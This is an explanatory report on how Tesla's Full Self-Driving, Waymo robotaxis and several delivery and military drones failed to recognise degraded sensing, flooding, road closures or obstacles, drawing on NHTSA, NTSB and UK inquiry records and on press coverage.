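Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it at all times. It uses only cameras to detect the road ahead. In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating four crashes that happened after cars using FSD entered areas of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One car killed a pedestrian, and another crash reportedly injured someone. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The fatal crash happened near Rimrock, Arizona, according to Fortune's *Fog dust and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024).

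NHTSA first described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. By 18 March 2026, when it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, its allegation was more specific. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a failure of FSD's degradation detection "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". The alleged defect is in how the software assesses its own condition, so it would not include a case where glare blinds the cameras but the software notices and warns the driver in time.

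The case now covers nine crashes and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before impact, or both. The agency found additional crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

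The agency learned of two of the nine crashes from the manufacturer and the other seven from mandatory crash reports or the media. It learned of none through complaints, possibly in part because a driver who never learned that the cameras were impaired would have no reason to complain about the missing warning.

### Why cameras can miss their own failure

Suppose a Tesla is following a lorry through light dust, and the detector loses the lorry against the pale background. If the degradation check uses the same images, it has to distinguish a hidden lorry from an empty road under a pale sky. Thick dust is easier to recognise because it also hides nearby lane markings, which can stay sharp in light dust even when whatever is further away is hidden.

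Glare can also affect a small but important part of the picture. A car 1.8 metres wide and 80 metres ahead fills only about 1.3° of the view, so a check that averages image quality over the whole frame might pass an image in which glare hides that car.

A radar could provide separate evidence. If it detected an object 80 metres ahead where the cameras showed nothing, the mismatch would suggest that one of the sensors was wrong. Tesla began removing radar from its system in mid-2021 and, according to NHTSA, developed its degradation detection as part of the same change.

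Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that radar made the combined data worse. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes him as saying that cameras had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. His argument has some merit, since a false radar echo can make a car brake unnecessarily, and the software has to work out which sensor to trust. But a radar that is too noisy to control the brakes might still be good enough to prompt a closer check of the cameras. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes messages in which Musk accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time. The article disputes this.

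The article takes its title from "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that the company gave to the agency. The agency says only that the document appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek thinks it almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar catches hazards that cameras miss, but the contents aren't public and the title alone is weak evidence.

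A car without radar could still check its cameras against other information. It could use its clock, position and heading to calculate when the sun will be directly ahead, and a weather service could warn it of fog, but neither would reveal a cloud of dust behind a lorry.

### Tesla's updates and the crashes that may be missing

Tesla reported the fatal crash to the agency on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to its degradation detection the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it.

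Even by Tesla's account, the update might have made no difference to the other six crashes. A crash could also be "affected" without being prevented, for example if the alert came half a second earlier. The result doesn't mean that the update catches a third of failures, because all nine crashes are cases in which the old system did badly. They can't show how often the new system would give false alarms or miss something the old one caught. In March 2026 the agency still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

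Tesla has also claimed a more complete solution to glare. In a companion document with the same title, NHTSA notes that the company announced a "direct photon-counting" capability on an April 2025 earnings call and said it eliminates the degradation from glare. The name suggests that the software uses the camera sensor's raw light readings, which could preserve detail that ordinary image processing throws away. This might help with glare as long as the light hasn't saturated the sensor, but it is less promising for fog and dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the lens. The agency has asked Tesla for test results, a list of the cars with the feature, and an assessment of whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

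Investigators have found nine crashes, but the true total could be higher. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. For example, a crash in fog might be missing if nobody had labelled the fog.

### Alert timing and confidence thresholds

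On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. The letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), covers most of the records needed to separate the four faults in the table above. The agency asked how the system identifies poor visibility, giving "confidence scores" and "sensor status monitoring" as examples, and what confidence value triggers each alert. It also asked for the number of alerts about degraded visibility in each crash, including any that the driver could not see or hear.

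It also asked for the delays at each stage: from when the fog, dust or glare first comes into view until the system recognises it, from recognition to an alert, and from the alert until the system disengages. A simple calculation shows why these delays matter. Take a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle, with a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The distance needed to stop is

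30 × 1.5 + 30² / (2 × 7) = 45 + 64 = 109 metres

so the alert has to come at least 3.6 seconds before impact. If it comes 2 seconds before, the driver starts to brake with 15 metres left and hits the vehicle at about 95 km/h. An investigator would find an alert in the log, but it would have done the driver little good.

Delays inside the software add to this distance. If the system took 2 seconds to recognise the glare and another second to issue the alert, the car would travel 90 metres before the driver received it. The glare would have to begin about 200 metres before the stationary vehicle for the driver to stop in time. A driver who was looking away would probably need longer than 1.5 seconds to react, and therefore more distance.

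In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver looking at the road could miss a silent yellow message, but frequent chimes for minor problems might have taught drivers to ignore the sound. The agency asked Tesla why it made the change and whether it had studied the effect on safety.

In a related request, the agency asked about changes since April 2023 that reduced false braking or slowing in poor visibility. A higher threshold could achieve this, but the software would miss more hazards, so the agency asked for counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. With those counts, it could tell whether an update had made the software better at recognising glare or had only moved the threshold.

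### What drivers knew

The agency infers from the circumstances of the nine crashes that drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities, or that they were responsible for stepping in. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers that the system can't drive by itself and that they must be ready to intervene. Ott (2026) described this argument in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, an article about a separate FSD investigation over traffic violations.

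A general instruction to supervise is a fair warning about responsibility, but drivers can't learn from it when the cameras have stopped working well. Drivers can see fog or a low sun but may not know how badly it affects the cameras. With a sun visor down, a driver might have a better view than a camera behind the windscreen and see no reason to take over.

Tesla's advertising may also have encouraged drivers to expect too much. The agency listed 15 public statements and asked whether each one implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla claimed that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post about FSD's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight. *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive* (Krisher, 2024) reported that an agency official had already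 asked the company in May 2024 to "revisit its communications" because they conflicted with its manuals. Whether these statements influenced any of the nine drivers is unknown.

Tesla's answers to NHTSA were due on 12 August 2026. A week earlier, Tesla asked for more time on eight of the requests, and NHTSA gave it until 23 September, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The eight include the requests about the individual crashes, photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the confidence value that triggers an alert. No public reply is known. After the Fairfield crash in October, Digital Trends still described the case as an engineering analysis, the last stage before the agency closes a case or presses for a recall. No later finding was known by December, so the defect remains an allegation.

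Tesla's answers may explain little even when they become public, because the company can file a redacted version and ask the agency to keep business information confidential. In a separate inquiry into Tesla's Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi, the agency asked 21 questions. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found that the public version of Tesla's reply contained no information.

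### Waymo's flooded roads

Waymo runs taxis with no human driver, so the software has to choose a safe response to a hazard rather than just alert the passenger. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo entered a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, and the current pulled it in. The city's airport recorded 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain that day, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026).

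Ten days later Waymo filed a voluntary recall of the 3,791 vehicles with the affected software. The figure does not show how many had driven into water. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* quotes the regulator as saying the software might let a car "slow and then drive into standing water on higher speed roadways".

Because the car slowed, "overconfident" describes this fault poorly. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) reports that the software recognised the hazard. If so, sensing worked at least partly and the response was inadequate. But the car's behaviour has other possible explanations. The software may have detected water and underestimated its depth, since the surface hides the road underneath. It may also have treated a slow crossing as safer than stopping on a fast road, where another car could hit it from behind. A published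 depth estimate, with its uncertainty, would help distinguish these explanations.

Slowing down is a sensible response to many kinds of uncertainty because it gives the sensors more time and makes a collision less severe. It helps much less in deep water, where a slow car can still stall or float. Software can therefore estimate the risk reasonably well and still fail if none of its available responses would reduce that risk enough.

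As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. IBTimes UK reports that every affected car had this update by 20 April, the day of the San Antonio incident. The company said it was restricting access to areas where flash floods might occur during intense rain. These measures don't require a car to recognise deep water, but they rely on good forecasts and on knowing where floods are likely, which is difficult when a blocked drain can flood a street that has never flooded before.

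The interim measures did not end the problem. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that in May, Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio because its cars had trouble avoiding flooded streets. Waymo paused service in Atlanta after one of its cars drove into a flooded street, even though the company had already issued a software update, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). The regulator said in May that the full remedy was still in development, and no finished one is publicly known.

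### The San Francisco storms of November 2026

On Wednesday 18 November a storm dropped 2.31 inches (59 mm) of rain on downtown San Francisco, close to the city's normal 2.6 inches for the whole month. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that Waymo had monitored the storm for hours beforehand and had reduced the number of cars on the road. The company suspended the service shortly after 11 a.m. According to the mayor, at least five Waymos had become stuck on flooded streets. One of them stopped with a passenger inside at a flooded intersection, and remote staff took half an hour to move it to the right-hand lane.

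Unlike the car in San Antonio, some of these cars stopped and blocked traffic. Engadget describes them as seemingly "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. It is hard to tell from a video whether a car's software correctly stopped it after detecting deep water or whether water had already disabled it. Stopping before deep water protects the passenger, but a stationary car in the only passable lane can delay an ambulance.

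Waymo was more cautious before the next storms. After several days of talks with the city, it paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, ahead of forecast rain and coastal flooding. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) quotes the company as writing, "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads".

This replaced each car's decision at a flooded street with a single decision for the whole fleet, based on the forecast. It resembles a drone operator's go/no-go check, and it keeps cars from being stranded even if they detect floods poorly. But passengers lose the service on streets that stay dry, and Waymo doesn't learn whether its cars would have coped.

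### Closed freeway ramps

In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones around Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the software had repeatedly failed to recognise the closures and construction zones, and that Waymo temporarily restricted where the cars could drive.

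A closed ramp is the nearest road equivalent of a temporary flight restriction. Driving on it is forbidden, and often dangerous, even if the lane is dry and the car's sensors are clean.

Unlike a flight restriction, a road closure usually has signs, cones or barriers that a car's sensors can detect. A robotaxi can therefore learn of a closure from these markers or from a live feed of roadworks. It can rely on the feed if a lorry hides the sign, and on the markers if the contractor closed the ramp earlier than planned.

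On 17 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing incidents that involved construction sites and emergency vehicles. Waymo then stopped using freeways in every state. The ban suggests that the department wasn't satisfied with the changes since June, but it doesn't prove that the recall remedy failed. Press reports of the order don't give the dates of the incidents, and some may have happened before the remedy reached the cars.

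### Safety records without matching exposure

Both companies point to the distances their cars have driven. Waymo says its cars have been 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, across 170 million fully autonomous miles. The Los Angeles Times analysed the regulator's data and found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymo vehicles caused no injuries. Tesla has written that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that this lets FSD react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare".

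These figures matter for judging overall safety, but like the invented drone fleet's yearly average, they can hide a serious weakness in bad weather. A hypothetical robotaxi fleet might have 99 crashes in 99 million miles of ordinary weather and 10 crashes in 1 million miles of heavy rain. Its crash rate would be ten times as high in heavy rain as in ordinary weather, yet its overall rate would be only 9% higher than its ordinary-weather rate.

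Tesla's nine crashes are equally hard to turn into a rate. Dividing them by 3.2 million vehicles would be misleading, because that total includes every car sold in the US that has ever had FSD activated, even if its owner tried it once on a clear day. The relevant figure is

crash rate in poor visibility = crashes in poor visibility / miles driven with FSD engaged in poor visibility

and nobody outside Tesla knows the denominator. If it were 10 million miles, the rate would be 0.9 crashes per million miles, and chance alone would leave a 95% range of about 0.4 to 1.7. If it were 100 million miles, every figure would be ten times smaller. Under-reporting could push the rate up in either case. The agency did ask for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather, so a complete answer to that request would still not supply the denominator.

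A fair comparison would also need the crash rate of human drivers in similar glare, fog or dust. Even then, the comparison could be biased because drivers decide when to use FSD. If cautious drivers switch it off in thick fog, most FSD miles in fog will be in lighter fog, and FSD could look safer than it would be in thick fog.

Waymo's stranded cars raise the same problem. The company gave over half a million trips a week in the spring of 2026, or about 71,000 a day. Five stuck cars would be 0.007% of a day's trips, but most of those trips were in other cities, far from the storm. If 200 Waymos (an invented number) were still on San Francisco's streets when the flooding began, five would be 2.5% of them. Waymo's decision to stay off the road on 23 November also makes its future totals harder to compare with those of human drivers, whose records include storms that Waymo now avoids.

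## Drone accident investigations

The Tesla case is still an open allegation, but investigators have published findings on several drone crashes. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) usually investigates these accidents and tries to determine a "probable cause" for each. A probable cause explains why the aircraft came down but doesn't necessarily include what was on the operator's screen, so most claims about a drone's confidence, like those about a car's, are inferences from its behaviour.

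### Two Amazon drones that shut down in the air

On 16 December 2024 Amazon was testing new software for its MK30 delivery drone at its range in Pendleton, Oregon. Shortly before 10 a.m. one drone dropped a parcel at a dummy house, flew back to its landing pad and began to land. At 217 feet (66 m) it cut power to all six propellers. Four minutes later another MK30 did the same at 183 feet (56 m). This account comes from *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg article based on NTSB documents and carried by Claims Journal. According to the NTSB documents, faulty lidar readings led the software to treat each drone as landed.

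The NTSB's probable cause, which RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces, is "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" that led to a loss of engine power in flight. That much is an official finding. How the altitude reading passed through the rest of the software is less clear, but an imagined landing routine shows how one wrong value can get past several checks. Suppose the software cuts the motors when three things are true:

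1. The height is below 0.3 metres.
2. The height has stopped changing.
3. The drone is in landing mode.

A lidar that wrongly reports a steady zero satisfies both the first condition and the second, because the software calculates the change in height from the same readings. The third condition is true on every approach, so a fault in this one sensor can shut the drone down despite the three checks.

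Later checks can then miss the error because they rely on it. Once the software has recorded "landed", a low-altitude alarm will not sound. A monitor that compares the motors' actual speed with their expected speed finds a match, since both are zero. A human could not have stepped in either, because a drone that loses all power at 66 metres hits the ground in less than four seconds.

A useful check would need information from another source. A sudden reading of zero was physically impossible, because even in free fall the drone could not have dropped 66 metres within a fraction of a second. Satellite positioning or air pressure could also have provided a rough height. Neither is accurate enough to judge the last half metre of a landing, but their errors are normally far smaller than 66 metres.

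### Did rain play a part?

Bloomberg reports that the drones were flying in light rain and that the update had made their lidar more prone to errors in rain. DroneDJ (2025) describes the change as an increase in the lidar's sensitivity. But according to FLYING, the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day.

The NTSB coded the weather as "VMC", for visual meteorological conditions, which means that visibility and cloud were good enough to fly by sight. That doesn't settle whether it was raining, because light rain is compatible with VMC. A weather station can miss a small shower, so both accounts might be right, but this is a guess, and the probable cause doesn't mention rain.

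The remedy depends partly on whether rain triggered the false readings. If it did, a weather check could have kept the drones on the ground until engineers found the fault. A weather check would not have helped if the day was dry, but a second source of height data could have exposed the error in either case.

### The missing landing switches

Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had such a source in its two squat switches, metal prongs under the drone that pushed in when it touched the ground. A person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the software confirmed a landing if two of the three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. At 217 feet both switches would have been extended, so a false lidar reading would not have been enough to confirm a landing.

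The benefit depends on how often the switches fail. Suppose each one sticks in the "landed" position on 1 flight in 1,000, independently of the other. Even if the lidar were wrong every time, the vote would confirm a false landing on only about 1 flight in 500.

Amazon called the Bloomberg article misleading. Its spokesperson said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She added that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than earlier models, and that regulators had reviewed the design. Amazon may also have had a practical reason to remove the switches. It designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens, but the MK30 drops parcels from about 13 feet and doesn't need to land there.

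The old voting rule addressed exactly this failure, although Amazon is right that nobody can rerun the accident, and an MK30 with switches would have had different software, perhaps with faults of its own. Amazon's remedy follows the same principle as the voting rule. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*, the company says it now uses "multiple sensor inputs" to keep false readings from causing crashes. Amazon paused deliveries in January 2025 to change the drone's software, although it told GeekWire (2025) that the Pendleton crashes were not the primary reason. The FAA approved changes to the altitude-sensing systems that March.

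### Earlier false landings in Britain

The British Army's Watchkeeper, a surveillance drone made by Thales, had already crashed after a similar error. In October 2014, a crew was landing one, WK031, at West Wales Airport. They worried that the laser altimeters would perform badly over the wet runway and that the resulting mismatch in height readings would make the aircraft abort its approach. According to FlightGlobal, they first overrode the check for height differences, then selected a "master override" that disabled every automatic abort. In turbulence, the aircraft's computer wrongly registered contact with the ground.

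The crew had a reason to distrust one check, and they ended up without any of them.

Another Watchkeeper, WK006, crashed at Boscombe Down in November 2015. The Defence Safety Authority (2016) asked its inquiry panel to look for significant similarities with the earlier crash. WK006 had a switch on its nosewheel, but The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) reports that it served only to stop the laser and radar from transmitting on the ground. The landing logic therefore didn't use this independent indication that the aircraft had landed.

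Air Marshal Dick Garwood, who headed the authority, wrote that the panel saw an "undefined safety risk" in flying with the flawed logic unless someone could show that no other conditions would produce a false ground contact. Pendleton shows why this demanding standard is sensible. Engineers can correct the response to turbulence or a wet runway, but the next false reading may come from dust or a software update.

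### Blocked airspeed sensors

A third Watchkeeper, WK042, crashed into Cardigan Bay on 3 February 2017 during a test of de-icing equipment. The Defence Safety Authority's service inquiry (2019), quoted in Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 200762* (2017), found that prolonged flight in cloud and precipitation had blocked the aircraft's pitot system, which measures the pressure of the oncoming air. The computer calculated a wrong airspeed from the bad measurements, the flight controls acted on it, and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift.

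The standard calculation at low speed is

v = √(2 (pₜ − pₛ) / ρ)

where v is the airspeed, pₜ the total pressure in the pitot tube, pₛ the static pressure of the surrounding air and ρ the air's density. Take an invented drone that flies at 35 metres per second in air of 1.2 kg per cubic metre. The pressure difference is 735 pascals. Now suppose a blockage seals the tube and traps the air inside. If the drone climbs 30 metres, the static pressure falls by about 353 pascals while the trapped pressure stays the same, so the computer calculates 43 metres per second.

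The autopilot then raises the nose to slow down. The drone climbs further, which pushes the false reading even higher while the real speed drops towards a stall. A descent lowers the reading instead. After losing 30 metres, the drone would appear to fly at 25 metres per second, and the autopilot would lower the nose and speed up.

The inquiry describes pitching oscillations, overspeeding and unstable flight close to the stall, which is consistent with errors in both directions. But a partial blockage behaves differently from a sealed tube, so the example shows only one way this could happen. The inquiry also says only that the manoeuvres "may have caused" damage to the left side of the tail.

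The aircraft's flight-envelope protection, which is supposed to keep it within safe limits, contributed to these manoeuvres. It was responding to the same wrong airspeed, so it made the flight less stable.

Satellite positioning offers a rough independent check of the airspeed reading. If the hypothetical drone moves over the ground at 30 metres per second into a headwind of 5, its airspeed must be about 35. A reading of 43 would stand out even if the wind estimate were wrong by 3 metres per second. The check would miss small errors, but in the climb described above the discrepancy grows as the drone slows down.

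At the end of the WK006 report, published less than two months before this crash, Garwood wrote that Thales's user documents called Watchkeeper "an all-weather aircraft". He said this was untrue and had probably led operators to expect more of the aircraft than it could do. The description implied that weather would never rule out a flight. However, WK042's crew included Thales staff, and the inquiry's statement of the cause doesn't blame the documents.

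### A crane that went up after the morning scan

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. The weather was clear and calm, with 10 miles of visibility. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), an independent website's copy of the NTSB's factual record, lets readers compare the information Amazon had with what was happening on the building site.

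| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 | The mobile crane arrives at the site |
| 6:58 | Amazon's ground crews scan the area and find no obstruction |
| 7:30–8:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 9:49 | The first drone hits the boom |
| 9:56 | The second drone takes off |
| 9:58 | The second drone hits the crane |

Amazon's crews normally scanned the area from rooftops twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The morning scan may have been accurate, but it was out of date within about an hour. With scans five hours apart, an obstacle that appears at a random moment between them goes unrecorded for two and a half hours on average. Hourly scans would reduce this to 30 minutes but would take much more work. The crane was already on the site at 6:58, so a crew that looked for parked cranes as well as raised ones might have had some warning.

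The planned route was about 200 feet above the ground. The crane operator estimated that the boom reached 197 feet and that the drones hit it at 150 to 165 feet. A drone that held 200 feet would have passed just above the boom, so either some of these figures are slightly wrong or the drones were lower when they hit it. A planner with the right crane height would still have needed far more than three feet of clearance.

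The NTSB's record doesn't cover onboard obstacle sensing, so it doesn't show whether the drones' own sensors detected the crane. It does show that the first drone kept its heading until its data stopped about 150 feet west of the crane. At the MK30's usual speed of 67 miles per hour, that is about a second and a half before impact. FLYING, however, describes the MK30 as designed to land safely when it encounters unexpected obstacles. The sensors may have missed the thin boom, the software may have failed to react, or Amazon may not have designed the drone to look for cranes in cruise. A gap in sensing is likely, but that is an inference, unlike the well-documented gap in the survey.

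Amazon concluded after an internal review that "there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them", according to AvBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane*. The company changed its procedures to watch for moving obstructions. Its conclusion makes most sense if ground crews were responsible for spotting a new crane, since the drones could then have worked as designed and still hit it.

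The second crash is harder to excuse. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025) gives the drone's departure time as 9:56:25, more than seven minutes after the first drone's data stopped. If a planner treats flights as independent, the loss of one drone barely changes the score for the next. But the two drones followed a similar path past the same crane, so the first loss was the best warning available. The record doesn't show what Amazon's staff knew during those seven minutes. A rule that stops launches on a route whenever a drone on it stops sending data would have prevented the second crash, though it would also delay parcels each time a radio link dropped out.

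The US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association argued that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes indicate a systemic problem. That seems right about the procedures, but the NTSB's factual record gives no probable cause. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025) reported that Amazon said it would resume deliveries there two days after the crashes, while federal investigations were still under way.

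### A drone and a firefighting aircraft

On 9 January 2025 a man launched a drone from the roof of a car park in Santa Monica, California, to look at damage from the Palisades Fire. He flew it at least 2,500 metres towards the fire and lost sight of it. The drone hit a Super Scooper, a firefighting aircraft with two people on board, and made a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in its left wing. The crew landed safely. The FAA had temporarily banned drone flights near the fires (U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California, *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone*, 2025).

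The restriction is therefore clear, but it is unclear what the pilot's app displayed. In a statement published in NBC Los Angeles' *Man agrees to plead guilty in drone collision with Super Scooper* (2025), his lawyers said that he had relied on the geofencing feature from DJI, the drone's manufacturer, which is meant to keep drones out of restricted airspace, and that it had failed. This is a claim by the defence, not a finding. The NTSB left the investigation to the FBI and planned no report or public docket, according to NTSB Reports' *January 9, 2025 · CL-415* (2025).

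The claim is plausible. Hunterbrook's *CHINA’S DJI, WORLD’S LARGEST DRONE MANUFACTURER, NO LONGER BLOCKS FLIGHTS OVER AIRPORTS* quotes DroneXL's explanation that geofencing around temporary restrictions depends heavily on a live connection, so the app may never have received this one. Or the app may have shown a warning that the pilot ignored. ABC7's *Culver City man who crashed drone into Super Scooper gets 2 weeks* (2025) reported that he described losing the signal and then contact with the drone in a letter to the court, but this happened during the flight and reveals little about the app at launch.

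There is no public evidence that he checked the FAA's notices, but he didn't need them to know that the flight was dangerous, because he flew because of the fire. He wrote that he should have recognised that it was irresponsible to fly anywhere near an active wildfire and rescue operation. The judge sentenced him to 14 days in prison, partly to deter others, according to Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025).

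PetaPixel's *Drone Pilot Who Flew Into Firefighting Airplane Attempts to Avoid Prison* (2025) reported that DJI has since announced it will no longer enforce no-fly zones, which leaves pilots to check for themselves. Pilots will have less reason to assume they may fly wherever the drone lets them. But the change also removes a barrier that could have stopped a careless pilot whose app had the right data.

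An earlier collision shows how such a barrier can fail even when the software works. In February 2020 a helicopter and a DJI drone collided, and this time the NTSB did investigate. According to Commercial UAV News, the person responsible for the drone flight's official authorisation never briefed the drone pilot, the company that hired the pilot forwarded the document unread, and the pilot didn't read it either. DJI staff then unlocked the drone for an altitude that the document didn't allow. The helicopter pilot also contributed by flying too low, having missed or ignored a notice about the drone. People passed on the authorisation as if someone else had checked it, much as software can pass on a false "landed".

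### Comparing the accidents

| Accident | Condition | Did the system represent it? | What the operator was told | Possible independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watchkeeper WK042, 2017 | Cloud and precipitation blocked the pitot system | Yes, as a wrong airspeed | User documents had called the aircraft "all-weather" | Ground speed and a wind estimate |
| Pendleton, 2024 | Software update gave a false height, possibly in rain | Yes, as a wrong height | Not reported | Landing switches, or another source of height |
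| Los Angeles, 2025 | Temporary ban on drones near the fires | Unknown; the defence says the geofence failed | Unknown | FAA notices, and the visible fire |
| Tolleson, 2025 | Crane raised after the morning scan | Not in the survey; onboard sensing unknown | No obstruction found at 6:58 | A later scan, or the loss of the first drone |

Official findings support the claims that the height was wrong at Pendleton and the airspeed was wrong in WK042, and the ban near Los Angeles is on record. The last column is an interpretation of what information could have exposed each problem. Nobody has shown that any of this information would have prevented the crash.

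Adding more factors to the planning model would have done little to help WK042 or the Pendleton drones. Their software already included height and airspeed, but the aircraft had no way to recognise that the values were false. At Tolleson, more recent information from outside the drone would have been enough.

### Flights that nobody investigates

Accident files include only some of the flights that went wrong. In November 2025 an Amazon MK30 drone clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, as it climbed away from a customer's garden. Amazon reported the incident and the FAA opened an inquiry, but FLYING reports that the NTSB classed it as a "non-action event" and didn't investigate.

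Uneventful flights with the same gap usually leave no record. The Los Angeles fires were a partial exception because the authorities were looking for drones. NBC Los Angeles reports that the FBI counted well over ten unauthorised drone incidents near the fires within the first few days. Most of them evidently ended without a collision and might have gone unnoticed without that search.

Studying only crashes makes it easy to misjudge how dangerous it is to fly with missing data. Suppose a company makes 9,000 flights without live obstacle data and loses 9 drones, then makes 1,000 flights with live data and loses 1. The loss rate is 1 in 1,000 in both groups, but an investigator who studied only the ten crashes would find that 90% of them involved missing data, and could mistake this for strong evidence against flying without it.
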